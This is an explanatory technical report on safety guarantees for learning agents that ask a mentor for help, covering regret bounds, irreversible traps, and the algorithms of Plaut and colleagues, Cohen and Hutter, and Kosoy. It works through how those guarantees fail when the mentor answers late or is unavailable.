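# Safety guarantees for learning agents when the mentor is delayed or intermittently available

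## Why a learner asks a mentor, and how the mentor can be late

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies how agents can perform well while they are still learning. Some online learning algorithms provably avoid irreparable mistakes nearly as well as a mentor does. The mentor is a person or a trusted policy that shows the right action when asked. The algorithms ask the mentor often at first and less often as they learn. The proofs for these algorithms assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. People who oversee real machines often cannot answer in time, because they get distracted or have other machines to attend to.

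### Rounds, policies and regret

A run consists of T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and camera image, the actions might be turns and speeds, and one policy might be to slow down whenever a person is within five metres.

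Most of the theory models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action, and each round yields a reward between 0 and 1. An action therefore affects both the immediate reward and the agent's next state. It can cause irreparable harm by putting the agent in a state from which it can't recover.

Regret measures how much worse the agent does than a comparison policy over the whole run. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, compare the agent with the best possible policy. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, compare it with the mentor, who may be imperfect. In their definition, the mentor and agent start from the same state and run separately for T rounds, and regret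 is the gap between their expected total rewards. Theorists usually count an algorithm as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T. If regret is √T, the average shortfall is 1% of the maximum reward per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million.

### Heaven or Hell

Agents usually achieve sublinear regret by trial and error. This fails if the environment contains a trap, a state from which the agent can no longer reach good long-run reward. The standard example is the Heaven or Hell problem, which Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, used to show that no single system can do well in every environment. Osband and Van Roy's version has three states and two actions. From the starting state, one action leads to Heaven, where the agent earns a reward of 1 in every round forever, and the other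 leads to Hell, where it earns nothing forever. The agent knows all of this except which action is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, no algorithm can bring expected regret below T/2. Better exploration does not help, because the agent can find out which action is which only by taking one, and it cannot undo that choice.

A trap can also be one action away from steady reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which the agent earns 1 each round it takes action a, but taking action b once moves it permanently to a state with no reward. A second environment swaps the two actions. An agent that keeps taking a to avoid the trap in the first environment falls into it in the second, so every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of them.

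Much of learning theory assumes this difficulty away. Some models reset the agent at regular intervals, and others require that every state be reachable from every other. Others judge the agent only against what was still possible from the states it actually reached, so an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well because nothing better is available there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this lenient standard is dangerous to aim for. It considers agents guaranteed to approach the best achievable behaviour, from wherever they stand, in every computable environment. If the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, where "incapacitated" means that it has lost access to anything that could destroy it. This happens because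 the agent must keep retrying every course of action, including any that would destroy it, in case one more attempt unlocks maximal reward.

Training in a simulator only postpones the problem. Kosoy points out that a simulation may not capture every detail of the physical world, and a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet something its training did not include. The agent therefore needs a way to learn about an untried action without trying it.

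### Why survival chances multiply

Sublinear regret is the wrong target when a single error can end the run. Suppose an agent makes √T mistakes in T rounds and each mistake carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, an error that no later good behaviour can repair. Over 10,000 rounds that is 100 mistakes, and the average added risk is only 0.1% per round. The chance of getting through all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Over longer runs the average keeps shrinking, and so does the chance of survival. (This is an original calculation, not a published result.)

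A small steady risk has the same effect. At 0.1% per round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1%.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore replaces the sum of rewards with a product. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, even if the rounds are not independent. Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

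The stricter goal is for total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero as the horizon T grows. Plaut and colleagues call this subconstant regret. If the mentor never errs, an agent with a risk of c/T in each round survives with probability close to e⁻ᶜ, however long the run. The 37% above is the case c = 1. To meet the goal, the risk per round therefore has to fall faster than 1/T. Within any one run, risk can still only accumulate. The guarantee compares runs of different lengths, with the algorithm's settings chosen for each length.

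The agent cannot measure its progress towards this goal, because it never observes the probability of catastrophe. It observes only whether a catastrophe has occurred, and by then the information is useless. The guarantee also means little if the mentor is unsafe, because the agent can easily match a policy that would almost surely end in catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues answer that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

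### The mentor protocol

With a mentor available, each round runs as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It decides whether to ask the mentor.
3. If it asked, it receives the action that the mentor would take in this state.
4. It acts.

In Heaven or Hell, a single question to a mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven reduces regret from T/2 to zero. In Kosoy's protocol, the agent instead hands the decision to an advisor, who takes the action, and the agent then observes the action and its result. In both cases, the environment does not change between the question and the answer.

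An agent that asked its mentor in every round would be as safe as the mentor but of little use. The theory therefore also requires the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, one algorithm can meet both this requirement and the safety requirement. To stop asking, the agent has to learn what the mentor would have said, so these results depend on how hard the class of possible mentor policies is to learn.

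Two standard quantities measure that difficulty. The Littlestone dimension is the smallest upper limit on its mistakes that a learner can guarantee against an adversary who adapts to its guesses (Daga and Ramu, 2026, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*). The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which policies from the class can produce every possible assignment of two actions, and it never exceeds the Littlestone dimension.

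The policies of the form "brake when the distance falls below c", for any c between 0 and 1, have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can always present another distance inside the interval where c might still lie. The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues need only a finite VC dimension if the states are chosen at least partly at random, but they require a finite Littlestone dimension if the sequence of states is fully adversarial.

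### How the answer can fail to arrive

The protocol places the answer before the action. Delay the answer by one round in Heaven or Hell and the agent must choose blind: half the time it matches the mentor, half the time it loses T − 1, and its expected regret is (T − 1)/2. The mentor's knowledge is then worth nothing, although it arrives only one round late. If the agent could wait safely at the start, the same delay would cost it one round of reward. (Both figures are original calculations.)

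A delay Δ is the number of rounds in which the agent must act before the mentor's answer comes, and it may be fixed or random. Random delay is familiar to people who supervise robots. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied people who watch a learning agent in simulation and take control when it errs. These people decide when to step in, whereas in the mentor protocol the agent asks, but they can be late in the same way. Some experts did not react in time. Others saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover, and in some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect people to grow less attentive as the agent improves. If so, delay depends on how well the agent has been doing, and a model that draws every delay from one fixed distribution will miss the long delays that follow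 a good record.

Even a mentor that answers promptly may limit how many questions it answers. The query budget k is the number of questions the agent may ask in T rounds. Plaut and colleagues bound the expected number of questions, so an unlucky run may use more. A hard cap is stricter, because an agent that has used all k questions must handle the next unfamiliar state without help.

A mentor can also be absent, so that no question gets through for a stretch of rounds. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical, and that an agent may have to behave safely by itself in the short term even where help will eventually come. The agent can prepare for a scheduled absence, such as when a supervisor goes home for the night, but a broken connection comes without warning.

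Stale advice is advice about a state that the agent has since left. If a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second waits three seconds for a reply, it has travelled 30 metres by the time a reply arrives saying that the lane ahead is clear. The mentor may have been right about the lane it was shown. If the vehicle stops to wait, the advice can still become stale because the traffic around it keeps moving.

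Finally, the mentor may be busy with other users. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars encountered thousands of dark traffic signals. The cars are designed to treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests, a backlog, and response delays that added to congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, which covers a later hearing, records that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes.

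The cars fell behind because one event made the situation unfamiliar to many of them at once. The queue was therefore longest when the answers mattered most, so a calculation based on the average waiting time would have understated the danger.

### Safety queries and training queries

The harm a late answer does depends on why the agent asked. An agent asks a safety query because its situation is unfamiliar, and it needs the answer before acting. It asks training queries at random times to learn more about the mentor's policy in general, and those answers can arrive after it acts.

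The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues uses both, though not under these names. In every round, with probability k/T, it asks the mentor and uses the answer to update its predictions. The underlying learner has already chosen its action for that round without the answer. Separately, the algorithm asks whenever the state is too far from relevant states on which it has already had advice, and it copies the reply.

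An original calculation shows how differently delay affects training queries and safety queries. Suppose a learner asks k = 1,000 questions over T = 100,000 rounds, and each answer is delayed by Δ = 50 rounds. If all the questions are training queries asked at random times, the expected number of answers outstanding at any moment is at most kΔ/T, or half an answer out of 1,000. If they are all safety queries, the agent acts 50 times after each one without the advice it asked for, so it may lack advice in up to kΔ = 50,000 rounds, half the run.

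A single question can serve both purposes. In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, the agent also tosses the coin in unfamiliar states, and it adds the reply to a safety query to the stored cases against which it judges later ones. A safety answer that comes too late for the decision that prompted it can therefore still protect the agent when it next meets a similar state, provided the first encounter did no irreparable harm.

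## Asking when a situation is unfamiliar: the regret guarantees

An agent that asks safety queries needs a way to test whether its situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues use its distance from earlier relevant answers, and two of their papers build guarantees on this test. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) bounds the chance of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026) gives a more general algorithm and extends the guarantee to total reward.

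### Local generalization

If a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot is probably safe to ignore too. Both papers turn this idea into an assumption called local generalization. Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the agent takes action a in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s. The assumption is that some constant L satisfies, for every pair of states s and s′,

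|μₜ(s, π(s)) − μₜ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The left side compares the action the mentor would take in state s with the action the mentor would take in s′, when both are taken in s. The right side is L times the distance between the two states, where each state is a list of n numbers. If L is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action for s′ in s changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

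The inequality rules out some kinds of danger. If the mentor's action in s is perfectly safe and the alternative is certain catastrophe, every state in which the mentor takes the alternative must be at least 1/L away from s. So wherever the mentor switches from one action to another, the two actions must be about equally safe. A driver who brakes when an obstacle is within 20 metres and coasts otherwise probably meets this condition, because close to 20 metres either choice is fine. A guard who turns back lorries over 10 tonnes from a bridge that collapses at 10.01 tonnes meets it only if L is very large.

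Whether local generalization holds also depends on how numbers represent the state. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good representation would place the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots far apart. The agent only needs to measure the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant answered state, using a representation in which local generalization holds. It does not need to know L or construct the representation itself.

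The guarantees need some assumption of this kind. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe with a sublinear number of questions is impossible in the worst case, even if the mentor's policy comes from a class with finite VC dimension and the states are partly random. Without that assumption, a single wrong action could be fatal even in a state very close to one the agent has asked about.

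### Why similarity is not enough

Local generalization alone does not make the problem solvable either. Plaut and colleagues show this with an environment in which the agent has two actions. The state is a number between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly at random in each round. They divide this interval into f equal sections and choose the correct action independently for each. The correct action is always safe. The wrong action is also safe at the edges of a section, but its risk rises towards the middle, where it reaches L/(2f). Because both actions are safe at every edge, the correct action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent therefore cannot use an answer in one section to infer the correct action in another.

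If the agent asks far fewer than f questions, it never asks in most sections. In those sections it can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. A wrong action carries an average risk of L/(4f), so over T rounds the risks add up to roughly (T/2) × L/(4f), or LT/(8f).

There must be enough sections to keep the agent ignorant, but few enough for its mistakes to matter. With T sections, the total is only L/8, however long the run is. Plaut and colleagues use about √(QT) sections, where Q is the number of questions. The agent still asks nothing in most sections, and the total becomes (L/8)√(T/Q), which grows without limit whenever Q grows more slowly than T. The agent's worst-case chance of survival therefore tends to 0. The mentor never causes a catastrophe, so the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's tends to 1.

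As an illustration, suppose L is 1 and the agent asks T^(2/3) questions. The approximate formula gives a survival chance of about 29% over a million rounds, 2% over a billion, and four in a million over a trillion. (This is an original calculation, which ignores the small share of sections in which the agent does ask.)

Both papers measure regret in this setting as the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's. This is stricter than subtracting the chances themselves, because that difference would approach zero whenever the mentor's chance of survival did.

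The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The class of possible policies has VC dimension f, which grows with the length of the run. The positive results rule out such policy classes by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of finite VC or Littlestone dimension. The finite dimension limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and local generalization limits how much harm each one does.

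### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm in the journal paper combines a default learner, which predicts the mentor's action, with a distance test that can overrule it. Before the run, the agent draws up a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives every candidate equal weight. Its store of answered states is empty. With two possible actions, each round then goes as follows:

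1. The agent observes the state.
2. The default learner proposes an action at random, choosing each action with a probability equal to the combined weight of the candidates that favour it.
3. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that state is more than ε away, or the store contains no such state, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer. This is a safety query.
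5. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.
6. With probability k/T, the agent also uses the mentor's answer for training, and asks for it if it has not already done so. It divides the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the mentor by e, about 2.7, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is a training query.

The distance test compares the current state only with stored states where the mentor chose the proposed action. Suppose that states are numbers, ε is 0.05, and the store holds two answers: "brake" at 0.30 and "drive" at 0.40. The mentor switches from braking to driving at 0.33, but the agent does not know this. The next state is 0.34, where the mentor would drive. If the learner proposes driving, the nearest "drive" answer is 0.06 away, so the agent asks, although the proposal was right. If the learner proposes braking, the nearest "brake" answer is 0.04 away,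 so the agent wrongly brakes without asking. Because the test does not check whether a proposal is right, it allows such mistakes, but it ensures that each one adds a risk of at most Lε.

The agent stores each safety answer, but uses it to train the learner only if the random draw in step 6 also selects that round. The proof requires the training rounds to be a fair sample of the whole run, and rounds that the agent picks because they are unfamiliar are not.

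### The three reductions

Plaut and colleagues prove the guarantee through three reductions, each of which carries a guarantee for one problem over to another. A different default learner can therefore replace the one above if its own guarantee is good enough.

The proof starts with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every round. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class with Littlestone dimension d, a suitable learner makes at most d mistakes, regardless of the number of rounds. For a class with VC dimension d, the bound is of order d log T + 1/σ. Here σ measures how random the states are, in the sense that no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution.

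The first reduction lets the learner see answers only in randomly chosen rounds, k on average, as in label-efficient prediction. Each of these rounds represents T/k rounds of the run, so the expected number of mistakes over the whole run is at most T/k times the bound for a run of k rounds. The rest of the proof needs a stronger bound than the regret of about √T that many standard learners guarantee. Such bounds are available because the class contains the mentor's policy.

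The second reduction adds the distance test, which turns the problem of avoiding catastrophe into an ordinary learning problem. In an unfamiliar state, the agent copies the mentor and adds no risk. In a familiar state, each mistake adds a risk of at most Lε, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the expected number of mistakes. For the logarithmic version of regret, the bound is this product divided by the smallest chance of avoiding catastrophe that any action can have.

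The agent must also not ask too often. Safety queries that follow a wrong proposal cannot outnumber the agent's mistakes. Among queries that follow a correct proposal, the states where the agent asked about the same action must all be more than ε apart, because otherwise it would have recognised the later state as familiar. A bounded n-dimensional region can hold only a limited number of such states, and this limit grows in proportion to 1/εⁿ.

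So far, the guarantees compare the agent's actions with the mentor's only in the states the agent reaches, so an agent already in Hell would appear to have done nothing wrong. The third reduction, from reward to avoiding catastrophe, fixes this without changing the algorithm. Local generalization now applies to transitions between states, meaning that using the mentor's answer from a state at distance r changes the probability of landing in any given set of next states by at most Lr.

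The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the catastrophe bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the payoff be the probability of moving into a chosen set of states. If the bound on total added risk is R, the probability that the agent is in any given set of states never falls more than R below the mentor's. Being in worse states then lowers the agent's reward by at most R per round, or TR over T rounds. Each wrong action loses at most one further unit of reward. Catastrophe regret has to be subconstant because the bound TR is sublinear only if R shrinks as T grows.

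### The rates, with numbers

The journal paper sets k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Up to constants and logarithms, the agent then makes T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. Multiplying this by ε gives a catastrophe regret of T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as the run gets longer. Multiplying that by T gives a reward regret of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of questions grows at the same rate.

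The conference paper uses a similar algorithm with different settings, so that the algorithm asks more questions but has lower catastrophe regret. The table compares the two for a million rounds and a two-dimensional state space, again without constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | Conference paper | Value | Journal paper | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity radius | T^(−2/(2n+1)) | 0.004 | T^(−1/(n+1)) | 0.01 |
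| Training queries | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 251,000 | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 100,000 |
| Safety queries after a correct proposal | T^(2n/(2n+1)) | 63,000 | T^(n/(n+1)) | 10,000 |
| Catastrophe regret | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | 0.06 | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | 0.1 |
| Reward regret | no bound | – | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 100,000 |

A reward regret of 100,000 is 10% of the maximum reward over the run.

This report's own calculation from the journal paper's proofs shows that the constants matter at this scale. It assumes L = 1, two actions, and states at most 1 apart. If the policy class has Littlestone dimension 1, the agent makes at most 10 mistakes on average, and its total added risk is at most 0.1. It asks at most about 160,000 questions, of which up to 60,000 are safety queries. If the class instead has VC dimension 1 and the states are fully random (σ = 1), the bound on total added risk is 2.8, which offers little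 assurance. This bound does not fall to 0.1 until the run is about 10¹⁷ rounds long. The theorem proves that the risk vanishes in long enough runs, but it does not show that a machine is safe over a run of practical length.

Much better rates are possible in simpler problems. For one-dimensional states, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that divides the line into small intervals. The agent asks when it first enters an interval and reuses the answer there. Once it has used an interval many times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half without an answer. The algorithm works for the policy "brake when the distance falls below c" even if an adversary chooses every state, although the class of such policies has infinite Littlestone dimension. By this report's own calculation from their theorem, with L = 1, a million rounds and distances between 0 and 1, one choice of settings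 gives a total added risk of at most 0.004 for at most 158,000 questions. These are all safety queries, so the agent needs each answer before it acts. The conference paper leaves open whether finite VC dimension is always enough against a fully adversarial sequence of states.

### Where the answer must come before the action

In Plaut and colleagues' models of catastrophe and reward, the agent sees the mentor's answer before choosing its action, but in their standard learning model, which covers the training queries, it sees the answer afterward.

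The learner makes its proposal in step 2 of the algorithm, and the training answer only changes the weights for later rounds, so the answer can arrive just after the action. The proof assumes that it arrives before the next round, so longer delays need a separate analysis.

Step 4, by contrast, requires the mentor to answer before the agent acts. The proof that no round adds a risk of more than Lε has two cases. In a familiar state, local generalization gives this limit. In an unfamiliar state, the agent copies the mentor, so the added risk is zero. If the agent has to act before the mentor answers, it cannot copy, and local generalization limits the added risk only to L times the distance to the nearest relevant answer. That distance is greater than ε, and if it reaches 1/L, the inequality permits a catastrophe with probability 1.

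Most queries can therefore wait until after the agent acts, but the safety guarantee depends on the ones that must be answered beforehand. In the journal paper's column of the table, training queries outnumber safety queries by ten to one, and the ratio grows with the length of the run. The bound on safety queries limits their total number but not when they occur, so an agent can go a long time without one and then need many in a row when it enters a new region.

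The conference paper's algorithm is less tolerant of delay. Asking is an action in that model, and an agent that asks receives the payoff of the mentor's action in that round. Even the training queries therefore rely on a prompt answer.

### Limits of the guarantees

The rates are weak when the state has many dimensions, because the agent needs enough answers to cover the whole space. Plaut and colleagues describe these bounds as "only barely sublinear". With ten dimensions, far fewer than a camera image has, and a million rounds, the formulas give about 534,000 questions, more than half the rounds, and a catastrophe regret of 0.53. Reducing the regret to 0.1 would take 10²² rounds, or about 300 billion years at a thousand rounds per second. These are original calculations, without constants and logarithms.

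The rates may be poor for reasons other than the possibility of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for reward regret, although it assumes that the agent can recover from every error. They expect that an initial set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably, since the agent would no longer have to cover the space with its own questions.

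The distance test also has to be perfect. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the system has learned from. Building such a detector is a major open problem, and it is also unclear whether existing detectors measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization. If a detector wrongly classifies a state as familiar, the agent does not ask for help, even if the mentor would have answered promptly, and the proof does not limit how bad the resulting mistake can be.

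Other assumptions limit practical use. The agent must observe the state completely and know the class that contains the mentor's policy. The algorithm is also expensive to run, because the list of candidate policies can contain up to (41T)ᵈ entries for a class of VC dimension d. For a million rounds, that is 41 million candidates if d is 1 and about 10³⁸ if d is 5. (These figures are original calculations from the paper's formula.)

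An earlier version of the conference paper also covers a mentor who stops answering at a fixed limit. If the agent asks g questions on average, Plaut and colleagues set the limit at √(gT). The chance of reaching it is then at most √(g/T), which goes to zero as the run gets longer, so the guarantee survives even if reaching the limit means certain catastrophe. For g = 100,000 and a million rounds, however, the limit is about 316,000 questions and the chance of reaching it could be as high as 32%. (These figures are an original calculation.)

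Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that "a mentor may not always be available" and propose studying cautious learning without one. An agent might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. Their current model cannot represent this because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. Neither paper gives a guarantee for a mentor who answers late or is away for part of the run.

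## Bayesian agents that hand decisions to a mentor

The distance-based algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need a complete view of the state and a sensible measure of distance. A Bayesian agent can work without either. It keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, weighs them by how well they have predicted events so far, and turns to the mentor when the plausible ones leave it in doubt. Kosoy designed one such agent, and Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed another in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. In both designs, the mentor acts in the agent's place in the same round that the agent asks.

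### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter assume very little about the environment. What happens next may depend on the entire history, and no situation need ever recur. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history and action. It also has a set of mentor-models, which are guesses at the mentor's policy. Every model has a prior weight. Each round then goes as follows:

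1. The agent multiplies the weight of each world-model by the probability that the model gave to the latest observation and reward, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. These new weights are the posterior. It updates the mentor-models in the same way, but only from rounds in which the mentor acted.
2. It takes world-models in order of weight, heaviest first, until they hold more than a share β of the total.
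3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any of these top models predicts. It selects the policy whose lowest value is highest, and that figure is the pessimistic value Y.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from the posterior, and computes the value X of following that mentor-model in that world.
5. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor acts. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

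A policy's value is its expected discounted reward, where a reward n rounds ahead counts γⁿ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. Cohen and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 0.95 and three world-models have weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The first two hold 0.97 of the total, so the agent plans with those and ignores the third. A short cut is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while the main road is worth 0.6 and 0.5. The agent prefers the main road because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the short cut. If the agent then draws the first world-model and a mentor-model that takes the short cut, X is 0.9. This exceeds Y by 0.4, so the mentor takes over with probability 20%. If the agent draws the second world-model instead, X is only 0.1 and the agent keeps control.

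Cohen and Hutter rely on pessimism for safety, but it makes the agent avoid anything new, including things that would be better. The mentor's main job in their design is therefore to explore, which the agent needs in order to perform well.

### The precedent theorem

They show that, with probability 1, any shortfall in the value of the agent's policy relative to the mentor's tends to zero, as does the probability of asking the mentor. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

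The safety result is about events that have never happened. Let E be any event that a program can recognize from the history and the latest action, within fixed limits on time and memory. The set of world-models must include every model within corresponding limits. Then, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent is never the first to cause E. Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c is a positive constant that depends on E. If the mentor never causes E either, E probably never happens. The designers do not have to describe E or even know that it is possible.

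The proof uses a variant of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the variant's weight stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the variant is always among the top models, and any policy that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose any policy with a positive worst-case value over one that causes E immediately. If no such policy exists, Y is zero and the mentor acts.

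The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent starts. If that raised w to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough. (Both figures are original calculations from the theorem.)

The theorem stops protecting against E once the mentor has caused it. It also covers only events that occur at the moment of action. Cohen's blog post announcing the design, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deals with slower disasters by treating "this action will probably lead to E" as a separate event. But that event may be much harder to compute than E and may fall outside the limits the theorem requires.

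### Inferring safety from what the mentor might do

Kosoy's agent has a finite number N of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor's policy. Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor, and calls an advisor "sane" if, in every state, it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and it takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some minimum p. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that an earlier version of the theory had a stronger requirement, that the advisor favour the optimal action over every other.

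A sane advisor can still be mediocre. If every action is safe, for example, even an advisor that chooses at random counts as sane. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so an agent that always delegated to such an advisor could have high regret.

The first condition lets the agent learn that an action is safe without trying it. If a sane advisor might take an action in some state, the action does not lead into a trap. The algorithm works in intervals:

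1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. In each round, it looks up the optimal action under that hypothesis.
3. If any surviving hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action.
4. It updates its beliefs from the new state and from the advisor's action, if there was one. It then discards every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold η.

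If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that every surviving hypothesis allows. When no such action exists, it delegates to the mentor.

Delegations are limited because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ on what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice shifts the agent's beliefs by at least order ηp. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηp).

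The threshold keeps an almost refuted hypothesis from blocking an action forever, but it also means the agent may discard the true hypothesis. If it does, its safety check no longer guarantees safety. Kosoy bounds the probability of discarding the true hypothesis by η(N − 1), where η is the threshold and N is the number of hypotheses. With a threshold of 0.01 and ten hypotheses, the bound is 9%.

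### The case γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸

Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1, and bounds it by a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ is 1 − 10⁻⁸, the agent in effect plans about 100 million rounds ahead. With the constants omitted, this gives:

| Quantity | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an interval | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | 100 rounds |
| Threshold for discarding a hypothesis | (1 − γ)^(1/4) | 0.01 |
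| Regret, scaled to between 0 and 1 | (1 − γ)^(1/4) | 0.01 |
| Regret, in units of one round's reward | (1 − γ)^(−3/4) | 1 million |
| Delegations | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | 100 |

The theorem bounds the chance of exceeding a given number of delegations. This is weaker than a guarantee of at most a hundred delegations in 100 million rounds, which would be a very light burden on the mentor. With every constant set to 1, the chance of more than 1,000 delegations is at most 0.01 + 100/1,000, or 11%, and the chance of more than 10,000 is at most 2%. Because of the 0.01 term, the bound stays above 1% however high the number is.

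The omitted factors are also large. The regret bound grows as N^(3/2), along with smaller factors for the number of actions, the minimum probability p and the cost of recoverable errors. For ten hypotheses, two actions, p = 0.1 and recoverable errors that cost nothing, these factors multiply to about 73. The regret bound is then 0.73 rather than 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. Bringing it back to 0.01 would take a planning horizon of about 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds. (The figures in this subsection are original calculations from Kosoy's formulas.)

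### The step that needs the mentor

Neither model defines what happens if the mentor does not respond. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm queries the mentor when Y = 0 or when X > Y + Z. The mentor's policy then supplies the action, and the algorithm has no fallback.

The two conditions for querying the mentor, Y = 0 and X > Y + Z, differ in what happens when the mentor is absent. The argument for this is original but based on the proof of the precedent theorem. If Y is positive, the agent already has a policy whose worst-case value is above zero, and that policy does not cause E as long as the gloomy twin is among the top models. The agent could follow this policy whenever the mentor was absent without changing the probability bound, and it would lose only a chance to explore. If Y is zero, every policy has the same worst-case value and the definition breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent might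 pick the action that causes E. The proof covers this case only by having the mentor act. A query triggered by Y = 0 is therefore a safety query, while one triggered by X > Y + Z with a positive Y serves the same purpose as a training query.

In Kosoy's algorithm, the line that carries out the chosen action does not handle an absent advisor. That action may be the delegation symbol ⊥, in which case the algorithm computes the next state from the advisor's action, so without an advisor there is no next state. The proof that the agent and advisor together avoid traps also relies on the advisor behaving safely in every delegated round.

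Here too, the agent has a partial remedy. It delegates when the action it wants might be unsafe, even if it knows of another action that every surviving hypothesis allows. It could take that other action while the mentor is away, which may cost reward but is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. If no action passes the check, the agent has nothing safe to do. (This is an original observation. Kosoy uses the same rule only after discarding the current hypothesis.)

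In both designs, the agent could still use a late answer to update its beliefs about the mentor's policy, but it would not learn what the mentor's action would have led to, because nobody took that action.

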